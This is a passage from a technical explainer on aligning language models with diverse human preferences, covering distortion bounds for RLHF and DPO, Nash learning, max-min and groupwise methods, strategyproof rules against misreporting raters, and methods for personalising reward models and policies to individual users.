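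If everyone's preferences were reversed, 20% of students would badly need the shorter answer and 80% would slightly prefer the one with the grant. The comparisons would still split evenly. But the grant answer is worth 0.2 on average in the original population and only 0.087 in the reversed one, while the shorter answer is worth 0.087 in the original and 0.2 in the reversed. A developer who sees only the choices cannot tell which answer to favour, however many students she asks.

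The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. At η = 4.6, the first tenth of a point of benefit raises the chance of choosing an answer by 11 percentage points, and the other nine tenths add only 38. Halpern and colleagues point out that choice frequencies would reveal average benefits if this chance rose in a straight line with benefit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can reliably learn even how answers rank by average benefit from anonymous choices.

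Averaging also treats one student's benefit as comparable with another's. That is a moral assumption, and no record of choices can confirm it.

### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the trained model delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means users lose nothing, and a distortion of 2 means they may get half the average benefit they could have had.

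Some distortion is unavoidable. Extend the example to 100 answers, of which one mentions the grant and 99 are equally good shorter answers. Every comparison splits evenly, so a training method can find the grant answer only by luck. A random guess is worth 0.088 on average when 0.2 was possible, a ratio of about 2.3. With more answers and a smaller minority, the ratio approaches

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

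Gölz and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a lower distortion than this if each person contributes one comparison. For large η the formula is roughly η/2.

| Choice sharpness η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF with no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
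| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Raters' hesitation is useful when they waver over small differences but not large ones, because it shows something about how much they care. Perfectly consistent raters don't reveal this, and the guarantee disappears as η, which measures consistency, grows without limit.

The proofs work by trapping the logistic curve between straight lines. If two answers are worth u and v to a person, then

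σ( η(u − v) ) − ½ ≤ η( L·u − ℓ·v )

where L = ¼ is the steepest slope of the logistic curve and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η is its average slope between 0 and η. The ratio L/ℓ is the formula above. Without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. The proof for the Borda count has to use the straight lines twice, so its upper limit is the square of L/ℓ. Gölz and colleagues also found populations in which the distortion is about η when η is large. The true worst case for RLHF without a penalty therefore lies somewhere between η and a multiple of η². DPO has the same distortion in their idealised setting.

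### The exchange over the KL penalty

Gölz and colleagues proved that, with a KL penalty, the loss from RLHF can grow exponentially in η. The following example of their construction has η = 10 and three answers, a, b and c. Nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b. One person in 5,000 gets 1 from b and 0 from the other two. Answer c appears in the comparisons 25,000 times as often as a or b, so a and b almost always face c and almost always lose.

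But b wins about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons with c, because its few supporters choose it nearly every time, while a wins about 2.2. The reward model therefore scores b above a, even though 73% of people would choose a over b directly. The reference policy writes a and b half the time each, and writes c so rarely that the KL penalty stops the trained policy from switching to it. The trained policy nearly always writes b instead. Users get an average benefit of 0.0002 when they could have had 0.1, which is 500 times as much.

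Without a penalty this could not happen, because the policy would write c. A penalty also makes the size of each score matter. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that two sets of scores that rank the answers identically lead to the same policy without a penalty, but can lead to different policies with one.

The example depends on people comparing answers that the reference policy hardly ever produces. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to this mismatch. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the later one is better read as a refinement than a rebuttal. It analyses a version of RLHF that clips rewards, limiting how extreme a score can be. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the reference policy. If no answer is more than 20 times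 as common in one as in the other, B is about 3. For a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order ηB, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two frequencies match, it is of order η, which is within a constant factor of the best that any rule can guarantee. A lay summary of the paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The two results are compatible, since Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open. The lower limit of about η/2 still applies to every method that sees one comparison per person. How much RLHF adds to it in practice remains in dispute. A developer is close to the favourable case if she asks people to compare answers from the reference policy itself, but may be far from it if she downloads comparisons between other models' answers, and the theorems give no way to calculate how far. The favourable result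 also concerns clipped rewards, so it does not automatically cover ordinary DPO.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of comparisons matters for real opinions. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option. By varying how often each option appeared in comparisons, they could change the order of the Borda counts for 306 questions and the winner for 136. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the order. They could not change the order for most questions, but the options were survey responses, and a language model can write far more varied answers.

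### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score. It builds on maximal lotteries, a voting rule in which the winner can be a set of probabilities instead of one option.

Suppose an assistant suggests dinner. Of its users, 40% rank curry first, then pasta, then salad. Another 25% rank pasta, salad, curry, and the remaining 35% rank salad, curry, pasta. Curry beats pasta by 75% to 25%, pasta beats salad by 65% to 35%, and salad beats curry by 60% to 40%. Whichever dish the assistant suggests to everyone, there is another that a majority would prefer.

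A maximal lottery is a mixture that does not lose to any alternative on average. Let c, p and s be the probabilities of suggesting curry, pasta and salad. The margins of victory are 0.5 for curry over pasta, 0.3 for pasta over salad and 0.2 for salad over curry. The mixture's average margin is then

- −0.5p + 0.2s against a rival that always suggests curry
- 0.5c − 0.3s against a rival that always suggests pasta
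- −0.2c + 0.3p against a rival that always suggests salad

Setting all three to zero gives s = 2.5p and c = 1.5p. The probabilities must add up to one, so the assistant should suggest curry 30% of the time, pasta 20% and salad 50%. Salad gets the largest share because it is the only dish that beats curry. The Borda count would choose curry, which has an average win rate of 57.5%, so RLHF without a penalty would suggest curry every night.

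Language models can write too many answers for anyone to solve such equations directly. Nash learning therefore trains a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. The policy then trains against opponents made from its earlier versions, learning to write answers that the preference model predicts most people would choose over theirs. A KL limit can keep the policy and its opponents close to the reference policy.

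This gives the lowest distortion possible. The trained policy at least ties with every policy inside the KL limit, including the one that is best for users. Let W be the average benefit from the trained policy and W* the average benefit from the best one. Averaging the straight-line inequality over a contest between the two gives

0 ≤ η( L·W − ℓ·W* )

so W*/W is at most L/ℓ. Gölz and colleagues proved that this holds for every population and every reference policy, regardless of which pairs people compare. They ran no experiments. Halpern and colleagues note that several recent methods for training language models use the same kind of self-play, but success in training is not evidence for the guarantee about benefits.

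Fairness here means majority rule. In the drummer example, message A beats both of its rivals by 60% to 40%, so the maximal lottery always picks A, even for the 40% who rank it last. Nash learning randomises when majorities form a cycle, but it does not give a minority its share of the answers. It also only partly solves the problem of clones. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies of an answer cannot affect the result, but near-copies can.

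### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from an egalitarian principle, that a policy should be as good as possible for the group that it serves worst. They first need to find the groups. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts her choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its own raters and repeats both steps until the groups settle. This requires knowing which choices came from the same person. The policy then maximises

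min over groups u of E[ r_u(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and makes a PPO update for that group.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews positive but not short, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both. The larger test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing raters from two groups. A single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time when the other group was ten times larger. After four rounds, the clustering had put every simulated user in the right group. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, using each group's preferences in turn.

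| Training | Win rate for group A | Win rate for group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, A outnumbers B 2 to 1 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, A outnumbers B 6 to 1 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Group B gained a lot from the method, and group A lost almost nothing. But the test used only 50 prompts, and the simulated groups had clear and stable preferences, which makes clustering much easier than with real people. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

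Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Choices determine the differences between a group's scores but not their absolute level. Suppose group 1 scores answer X at 2 and Y at 0, and group 2 scores X at 0 and Y at 2. Adding 10 to both of group 1's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes group 2 the worst-off group whatever the policy does, so the max-min rule picks Y. Adding 10 to group 2's scores instead makes it pick X. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't change how an average ranks the answers, because it raises every answer's average equally. They proved that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages give an order that choice data can determine. A max-min rule therefore needs some outside standard for comparing how well off the groups are.

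In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) compare each group's result with the best result that one fixed mixture of answers could give that group. Their method keeps a separate mixture for each of several named groups, such as people over a certain age or people with children. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of their mixtures, and each comparison she makes updates the mixtures and weights of all her groups. They prove that this method achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, still with one comparison per person. If the members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

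They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one choice per person. Among six overlapping groups, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when all four coffees were served equally often without any training. Training on the whole population had raised the average benefit but made several groups worse off. In a similar study with artificial ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", written and judged outside any training run, the figures were 1.07 for their method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

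These losses are far smaller than the worst case. The simulated raters in the main tests were perfectly consistent, and the theorems give no guarantee for such raters. With η = 4, the method's distortion on the coffee data was 1.09, compared with the theorem's upper bound of 2.07. However, the tests kept every mixture fairly close to equal shares, which limits how much any method can gain or lose. Neither study trained a language model.

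### New loss functions and ensembles

A developer can also keep the single score and change the loss, and with it the voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed smooth versions of two majority-based rules. One is Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats. The other is Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. Let Δ be the score of one answer minus the score of another, and let y be +1 if the person chose the former and −1 if she chose the latter. The losses are

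soft Copeland = −y · tanh( k·( σ(Δ/τ) − ½ ) ) + (λ/2)·Δ²

soft Kemeny = σ( −y·Δ/τ )

The constants k and τ control how sharply each loss distinguishes a win from a defeat, and the term with λ keeps the scores finite. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, both flatten out when the gap between the scores is large. The loss for a very wrong prediction is then only slightly higher than for a moderately wrong one, so lopsided comparisons lose their extra influence.

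With 100 comparisons of each pair of messages in the drummer example, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 80 of the 300 choices, and the ranking B, A, C contradicts 100. A sharp Kemeny loss therefore puts A first, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss put B first. However, losses like this are almost flat where the model has scored a pair very wrongly, so training barely corrects those pairs, whereas DPO concentrates on them.

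The theory behind the soft Copeland loss is also narrower than its name suggests. An and colleagues proved that the loss identifies which option the majority prefers in a single pair. When the loss is very sharp and summed over many pairs, it amounts to counting contradicted choices, which is Kemeny's criterion. Their experiments used artificial data, not language models.

Another approach replaces the single score with a calibrated ensemble, a set of reward models that disagree in the same proportions as the population. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, so do 60% of the models. In the drummer example, three models that rank the messages A, B, C and two that rank them B, C, A reproduce every majority exactly. If the developer trains a policy on each model and picks one at random for each request, users get A 60% of the time and B 40%, which is fair in the sense of proportional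 representation. An ensemble can also reproduce the dinner cycle, which no single score can.

The ensemble still doesn't account for how much people care. In the grant example, where choices split evenly, it would give each answer half the time. The average benefit would be 0.144 in both the original and the reversed population, when 0.2 was possible. The developer would avoid the worst outcome but still not know which answer is better.

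### What richer data buys

Suppose half of all choices favour a firm message and half a friendly one. One choice per person cannot show whether everyone is indifferent or the population has two camps with strong views, but two choices can. If each person judges two similar pairs and everyone is indifferent, about 25% of people will pick the firm message twice, 25% the friendly one twice, and 50% one of each. If the population is sharply divided, almost nobody will pick one of each.

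Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences if each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features and some mild conditions hold. The developer can then pursue goals other than maximising the average benefit. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits together favours the first. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also identify preferences almost completely, under other assumptions. Response times can help too, because the time someone takes to choose can reflect how strongly she prefers one answer, although it must also depend on how long the answers are.

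Collecting several comparisons from each person helps with average benefit only if the developer is willing to overrule majorities. Even with this data, the lower limit on distortion still applies to any rule that almost never picks an answer that loses to every rival. Gölz and colleagues proved this by adjusting their example so that the best answer narrowly loses to every rival. In the grant example, overruling the majority would mean mentioning the grant even though slightly more than half of all choices went against it.

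Shirali and colleagues used information about raters to improve DPO. Let h be the margin between two answers in the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO predicts that a share σ(h) of people will choose the higher-scoring answer. That is wrong when people differ, because the average of a curve is not the curve at the average. Their corrected version predicts

σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V

where V is the variance, across users, in how much better one answer is than the other, and α sets the strength of the correction. Anonymous labels cannot reveal V, but pairs of labels from the same person can. In a population where half the people choose an answer 90% of the time and half choose it 10% of the time, someone asked twice would choose it both times in 41% of cases. If everyone were indifferent, it would be 25%. The excess of 16 points is the variance in people's choice probabilities, from which the method calculates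 V. In an artificial world with 40 possible answers and three types of user, ordinary DPO preferred answers in the middle that had a lower average reward, and the correction moved the policy towards the best ones.

A DPO-style loss can learn the correct average exactly if every type of user labels every pair and the model trains only on pairs where all types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one person chooses an answer that is better for her by d are e^d. Multiplying these odds across types gives the odds that everyone chooses the answer rather than everyone rejecting it, so the logarithm of the result is the sum of the differences. Suppose one type gains 4 from an answer and two types lose 1 each. The two types that lose would tend to reject the answer, but the sum is +2, so unanimous choices favour it by e^2 to 1, or about 7.4 to 1.

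The three types agree only 8% of the time in this example, so the method discards the other 92% of the data. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, every DPO-style loss that learns the correct average must discard all disagreements.

They tried this loss on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The share of test pairs that DPO ordered correctly by average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. For a separate reward model, it rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. To build the training data, they redrew the simulated labels until all three types agreed, so the test did not measure what is lost by discarding disagreements. As a more practical route, they suggest training one reward model per type, averaging the scores, relabelling the data with that average and then running DPO. This uses all the data but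 requires a reward model for every type and enough labels to train it.

### Raters who misreport

A rater who wants to influence a widely used assistant may misreport her preferences, as message A's supporters could under the Borda count. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting.

One way to limit the effect of exaggeration is to use medians. The Median-of-MLEs learner fits a reward model for each rater by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), the usual method, and takes the median of the results. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes this learner, which other researchers proposed, as approximately strategyproof. If five raters give politeness weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last rater exaggerates her weight to 50, the mean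 rises to 12 but the median stays at 3.

Wojtowicz and colleagues studied what happens after the developer has estimated each person's preferences. In a random dictatorship, the developer picks one person at random and follows only her preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if she is picked, and then telling the truth serves her best. If everybody agrees, the method does what they all want.

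Keeping a separate model for every possible dictator would be impractical, but Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that one model can have the same average effect. They assume that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Let α be the difference in features between the two answers to a question, and θ the model's weights. They define the model's impact as

ψ(θ) = E[ α · ( σ(α·θ) − ½ ) ]

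averaged over the questions that the model will face. A person with weights θ_n gains θ_n·ψ compared with tossing a coin between the answers. Since everyone's gain depends on the impact in a straight line, a random choice between models is worth the same to each person as one model with their average impact. Such a model always exists, at least as a limit. Ordinary training on anonymous labels even produces it by itself if raters choose without any randomness and each rater supplies the same share of labels for every question. Policy training that enlarges the majority's lead would then undo this result.

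The model could instead decide each question by a vote. This is also strategyproof under the same assumptions, because only the direction of a person's preference counts, so she gains nothing by exaggerating it. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrated the effects of such rules with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models.

Both rules keep people honest by ignoring how much they care about the answer. In the grant example, a random dictatorship gives the grant answer only 20% of the time, which yields an average benefit of 0.11 out of a possible 0.2. A majority vote never gives it.

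## How can a model be fitted to one user's preferences?

Suppose Ana and Ben both ask an assistant how a heat pump works. Ana wants technical detail and dislikes chatty writing, and Ben wants the opposite. We can describe an answer by two features, technical detail and chattiness, and give Ana the weights (1, −1) and Ben the weights (−1, 1). To score an answer for one of them, we multiply each feature by that person's weight for it and add the results.

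Suppose Ana and Ben compare two answers, one of which has a point more detail and a point less chattiness than the other. The more detailed answer scores two points higher for Ana, so under the Bradley-Terry model she chooses it 88% of the time. Ben chooses the other answer 88% of the time. If they each label the same number of such pairs, each answer wins half the comparisons, and an ordinary reward model has the lowest loss when it gives both answers the same score. That loss is 0.69, no better than guessing. A model that also took the user's identity as input could reduce it to 0.37.

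Adding the user as an input to the reward model, r(x,y,u), would solve the problem if every user supplied plenty of data. But fitting a reward model usually takes thousands of comparisons, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and few people will make that many. When Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, removed the least active people from the PRISM dataset, the remaining 1,287 still averaged only about six conversations each. A new user has no history, which designers of recommendation systems call the cold-start problem. A practical method therefore has to learn almost everything from other people and need very little data from the user.

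### A few weights per user

Reward factorisation leaves only a short list of weights. It assumes that everyone judges answers by the same few features and that people differ only in how much they care about each:

r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y)

φ(x,y) is the list of features, which a neural network computes from the prompt and the answer, and w_u is user u's list of weights. Nobody has to name the features in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training data in a grid with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. They then look for the features and weights that best explain the recorded choices. Film recommendation systems have long filled in missing ratings in a similar way.

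Learning both at once is unstable, because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. The team therefore starts from a standard matrix decomposition of the grid and penalises large weights. Once training has fixed the features, adding a new user is an easy problem with a single best solution. Let d be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The new user's weights minimise

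loss = −Σ log σ( w · d ) + (c/2) · ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and c sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose Ana makes three choices. She picks an answer with more detail and less chattiness, so d = (1, −1). She then picks the more detailed of two equally chatty answers, d = (1, 0), and the less chatty of two equally detailed ones, d = (0, −1). Detail and chattiness play mirror-image roles in these choices, so the best weights have the form (v, −v). With c = 1, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

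v = σ(−2v) + σ(−v)

which holds at v ≈ 0.59. The estimate (0.59, −0.59) points in the right direction but is smaller than Ana's true weights. For another pair like the first, the model now predicts that she will choose the detailed answer 77% of the time. The prediction was 50% before she made any choices, and the truth is 88%. Without the penalty the weights would grow without limit, and the model would be certain of her tastes after three choices.

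Such certainty would be a mistake, because people's choices vary. Under her own weights, Ana would pick the chattier answer in the third comparison 27% of the time. If she did, the estimate would become (0.69, 0.11) and the prediction would drop from 77% to 64%.

With so few choices to learn from, the system must select its questions carefully. Shenfeld and colleagues look for the pair on which the current estimate could be most wrong, then write answers to match. Ana's first choice showed how she trades detail against chattiness, but not whether she would like an answer with more of both, so the next question should offer her one answer that is more detailed and chattier than the other.

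In tests with simulated users, five answers from a new user were enough to beat an ordinary reward model. With real people, about ten answers produced responses that won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's defaults. However, the shared features can fit the people in the training data too closely. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* (2026) tested this with very diverse simulated users. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues scored 94.4% for users seen in training but 81.1% for new ones, below the 90.5% of a model with no personalisation. The paper's own variant of factorisation scored 95.1% for new users.

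Weighted sums also assume that if some detail is good, more is better. PAL, another method from the same period, can represent a preference for a moderate amount. As Shenfeld and colleagues describe it, PAL gives each user an "ideal point" in a space of answers and ranks answers by how close they are to it. Someone whose ideal length is 150 words will prefer a 150-word answer to one of 50 or 400 words. A single weight on length cannot represent that preference. To save data, PAL builds each user's preferences from a limited set of shared prototypes, so it only has to learn a new user's mixture of them.

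### Inferring a hidden description of the user

Variational preference learning avoids fitting anything to the new user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that reads a handful of one person's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector z. The reward model then takes z as an extra input, r(x,y,z). Training maximises

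E[ log p(choice | x, y₁, y₂, z) ] − KL( q(z | earlier choices) ‖ p(z) )

The expected log-probability is high when z helps to predict the person's choices. The KL term keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a fixed prior p(z), which represents the model's assumptions about someone whose choices it hasn't seen. z therefore stays close to the prior after a few ambiguous choices but can move far from it after a few revealing ones. After training, the encoder processes Ana's three choices once, and the reward model can immediately score answers for her.

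Fitting a model to one user's preferences requires only one addition to ordinary RLHF data, a record of which choices came from the same person. Distributional preference learning, an earlier method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, can detect that people disagree about an answer, but not which side a particular user is on.

Poddar and colleagues found that the fitted differences between scores can be much larger for one user than for another. If the gap between two answers is 20 points for Ana and 2 for Ben, a policy trained on both gains ten times as much from pleasing Ana. To fix this, they converted the scores into chances of winning a comparison, which always lie between 0 and 1. They tested the method on three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks with users whose preferences conflict, and report that it predicted rewards 10–25% better than existing approaches.

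### Learning how to adapt

Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai and colleagues, combines the weighted sum of features with a better starting point. The system begins with shared weights w₀ and takes one step downhill on the new user's loss:

w_u = w₀ − a · ∇loss(w₀)

Suppose w₀ is (0, 0) and the step size a is 1. Each choice then moves the weights by half its d, so Ana's three choices give ½ × [(1, −1) + (1, 0) + (0, −1)] = (1, −1). One step happens to reach her true weights here, but the result generally depends heavily on the starting weights and the features, so the method trains both. It repeatedly takes a person from the training data, adapts the weights to a tenth of her choices, and checks the predictions on the other nine tenths. It then adjusts the starting weights and the features so that the next adaptation works better.

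Averaging this error over people would favour those with common tastes. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply each person's loss L by a weight, σ( (L − τ)/0.5 ), where τ is set so that about half the people have a loss above it. With τ = 0.6, a person with a loss of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.69 and a person with a loss of 0.3 gets 0.35.

On PRISM, the method correctly predicted 65.3% of people's choices, compared with 64.4% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy was almost the same for new users as for those seen in training. Part of the small gain came from using a newer set of features, since accuracy was 64.9% with the older set that most rival methods used. Accuracy was about 38% for the worst-served tenth of users, although some users will fall below 50% by chance when each has so few test choices.

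One list of weights per person also ignores the situation. Ana may want detail at her desk and brevity while driving. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that writes out its reasoning instead of producing only a score. The model reads some of the user's past choices and the current request, then describes what the user probably wants in this situation. It turns that description into a weighted rubric and scores each answer against it.

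P-GenRM was first trained on example evaluations from OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for giving the person's chosen answer a higher score than the other one. A second reward, with half the weight, was for covering preferences that the person had stated or a model had inferred.

When the system scores an answer, it can write several rubrics for the user and average the results. It also borrows from similar people. The team grouped users around 50 prototypes, and P-GenRM scores the answer again using the preferences of a few of the user's nearest neighbours. The final score is

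(average score under the user's own rubrics) + (average score under her neighbours' rubrics)

The 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM, using a single rubric, predicted 65.3% of the choices in a filtered version of PRISM, compared with 63.3% for a reward model without personalisation. Adding 16 rubrics for the user and 8 for similar users raised its accuracy to 68.1%. Accuracy fell to 57.7% with only the similar users' rubrics, so they are useful alongside the user's own rubrics but work poorly without them.

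Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested the cold-start case on a different dataset, where the system had to rank six answers for users with short histories. P-GenRM's rankings had a correlation of 0.64 with a reference ranking, compared with 0.62 for a general-purpose model about 30 times its size. Three language models produced the reference ranking, so the result does not show that the users would have agreed.

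### Adapting the policy itself

A personalised reward model only scores answers. A developer can use it to steer the language model as it writes each answer, as Shenfeld and colleagues do without changing the model's weights, or train the language model to respond to the user directly.

The simplest option is to train a separate adapter for each user with DPO. But an adapter trained on only a few choices can overfit to them and damage the model's general abilities, as Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*.

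Personalised RLHF instead shares one language model among all users and gives it a user embedding e_u, a short vector that stands for the person. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a version in which a lightweight user model learns from people's feedback, without anyone having to state her preferences. In its DPO form, the loss is the familiar one with an extra input:

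loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x,e_u)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x,e_u)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Ana's and Ben's opposite labels no longer cancel, because the policy gets a different embedding with each.

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of policy with embeddings learned as in PAL. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of an unpersonalised model, using a description of each simulated user that the tested models never saw. One variant of PAL won 79% of the comparisons on media reviews, where users differed in the sentiment and length they liked. It won only 51% on scientific explanations for different levels of education, and 28% in open-ended role-play with complex personas. An embedding can apparently capture simple differences in taste but make answers worse when the differences are complicated.

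Instead of an embedding, few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) uses a prompt containing a few of the user's labelled comparisons, followed by her new request. Training with DPO across many users teaches the model to infer a person's preferences from such examples, so adding a new user requires no further training. This combines DPO with the meta-learning idea behind Meta Reward Modeling. Chen and colleagues tried a baseline of this type with four or eight comparisons per user. Its win rate was 90% on reviews, 56% on explanations and 39% in role-play. The examples added about 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) to every request, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

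Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*, apply DPO to a small hidden variable without changing the language model. They first train an encoder that compresses an answer into a code of 32 numbers, and an adapter that uses such a code to steer what the language model writes. This training happens once for all users and needs no preference data, because it uses the model's own answers.

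For each of a user's preference pairs, the method then draws random codes and ranks each code z by the ratio

q(z|x,y_w) / q(z|x,y_l)

which measures how much better the code fits the chosen answer than the rejected one. Imagine a code with only one number, where the encoder places the chosen answer around 1 and the rejected one around −1, both with a spread of 1. The ratio is then e^(2z). A code of 0.5 gets 2.7 and a code of −0.2 gets 0.67, so 0.5 counts as the winner of a new preference pair, one made of codes instead of texts. DPO on these pairs trains a small network that produces codes to suit this user. The large model does no work at this stage.

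With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, latent-variable DPO took 0.63 hours to train on each new preference, compared with 4.27 hours for DPO with a LoRA adapter, and the results were slightly better. Preparation took 26 hours instead of 2, so the method saves time from the seventh preference onwards. But the "users" were single traits, such as liking positive film reviews or replies that ask questions, and each came with tens of thousands of preference pairs. The method shortens training on a user's data but does not reduce the amount of data needed, which is the harder problem for Ana.

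### Mixing models trained for single traits

A developer can avoid learning about individuals by training a model for each of several traits in advance. Personalized Soups, proposed in 2023, does this and then averages the models' weights in proportions that suit the user:

θ_u = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Kθ_K

Here θ_k is the full set of weights of the model trained for trait k, and a_k is the share the user gives to that trait. Ana's merged model would include large shares of the technical and terse models. Merging is simple arithmetic, and the merged model runs as fast as a single model.

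In a model soup, which blends the weights of separately trained models, the number of models to train grows in proportion to the number of traits, while the number of combinations grows exponentially. Ten traits with two opposite poles each, such as terse and chatty, require 20 models, which cover 1,024 combinations. That is far fewer than one model per combination, but a detailed description of people would still require many models. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes preferences along 90 dimensions, each of which a person may like, dislike or not care about. A soup would need 180 models to cover them. In theory these would serve about 10^43 kinds of person, but a blend of so many models is not guaranteed to behave as intended, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights.

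Other methods combine the models' predictions for each piece of text instead of merging their weights. The system then has to run every relevant model throughout the answer.

Model soups need hardly any data from the user if she can specify how much weight each trait should get. But many people cannot put numbers on their tastes, and there is no model for a preference outside the developer's list of traits.

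### Written profiles and remembered facts

The remaining methods describe the user in text, which any language model can read. The user may write this profile herself, or the system may collect facts from earlier conversations. Xie and colleagues note that such memories can improve an assistant without any preference feedback, on the assumption that people like to be remembered. However, facts about a user are only indirect evidence of her preferences. Ana is an engineer, so she is more likely to want technical detail about heat pumps, but she may not want that detail in the evening, after a day of technical work.

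Li and colleagues trained a model to draw such inferences from profiles, posts and past choices, using 1.3 million examples taken largely from the discussion site Reddit. Given only two past interactions, it picked the preferred answer 54% of the time, while rival methods reached 51% with sixteen, but both figures are close to guessing. Because the Reddit data was anonymous, the team assembled each "user's" history by searching for posts that expressed similar preferences, which could have come from different people.

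POPI, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains one language model to summarise a user's preferences from their comparisons, and a second model answers requests with that summary in its prompt. The summary's reward is the negative of the second model's DPO loss when it uses the summary. Suppose that without a summary, the second model's margin between Ana's chosen and rejected answers is zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the summary "prefers precise technical terms" raises the margin to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.47, so this summary earns a higher reward than one that leaves the margin at zero. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm described earlier, then makes the first model more likely to write useful summaries.

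The summaries became much shorter during training, even though the loss did not penalise length. For scientific explanations, they averaged 53 tokens, compared with 3,175 for the raw comparisons.

| Added to the prompt of an untrained answering model | Explanations | Reviews | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's raw comparisons | 49% | 53% | 35% |
| Summary by an untrained model | 47% | 58% | 39% |
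| POPI summary | 64% | 81% | 55% |

These are win rates against answers with no personalisation, again with GPT-4o as the judge. Telling the untrained model to write shorter summaries did not help, so the improvement came from what the summaries contained. The same summaries also worked with models that had played no part in the training, with an average win rate of 71% on explanations across eight such models. But users in that test differed only in which of five educational levels they had, and a summary such as "child-centric language and simple definitions" is almost enough to identify the level. Role-play has more varied personas, so it is closer to the difficulty of personalising for real people, and the gains there were much smaller.

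### Asking at the time of use

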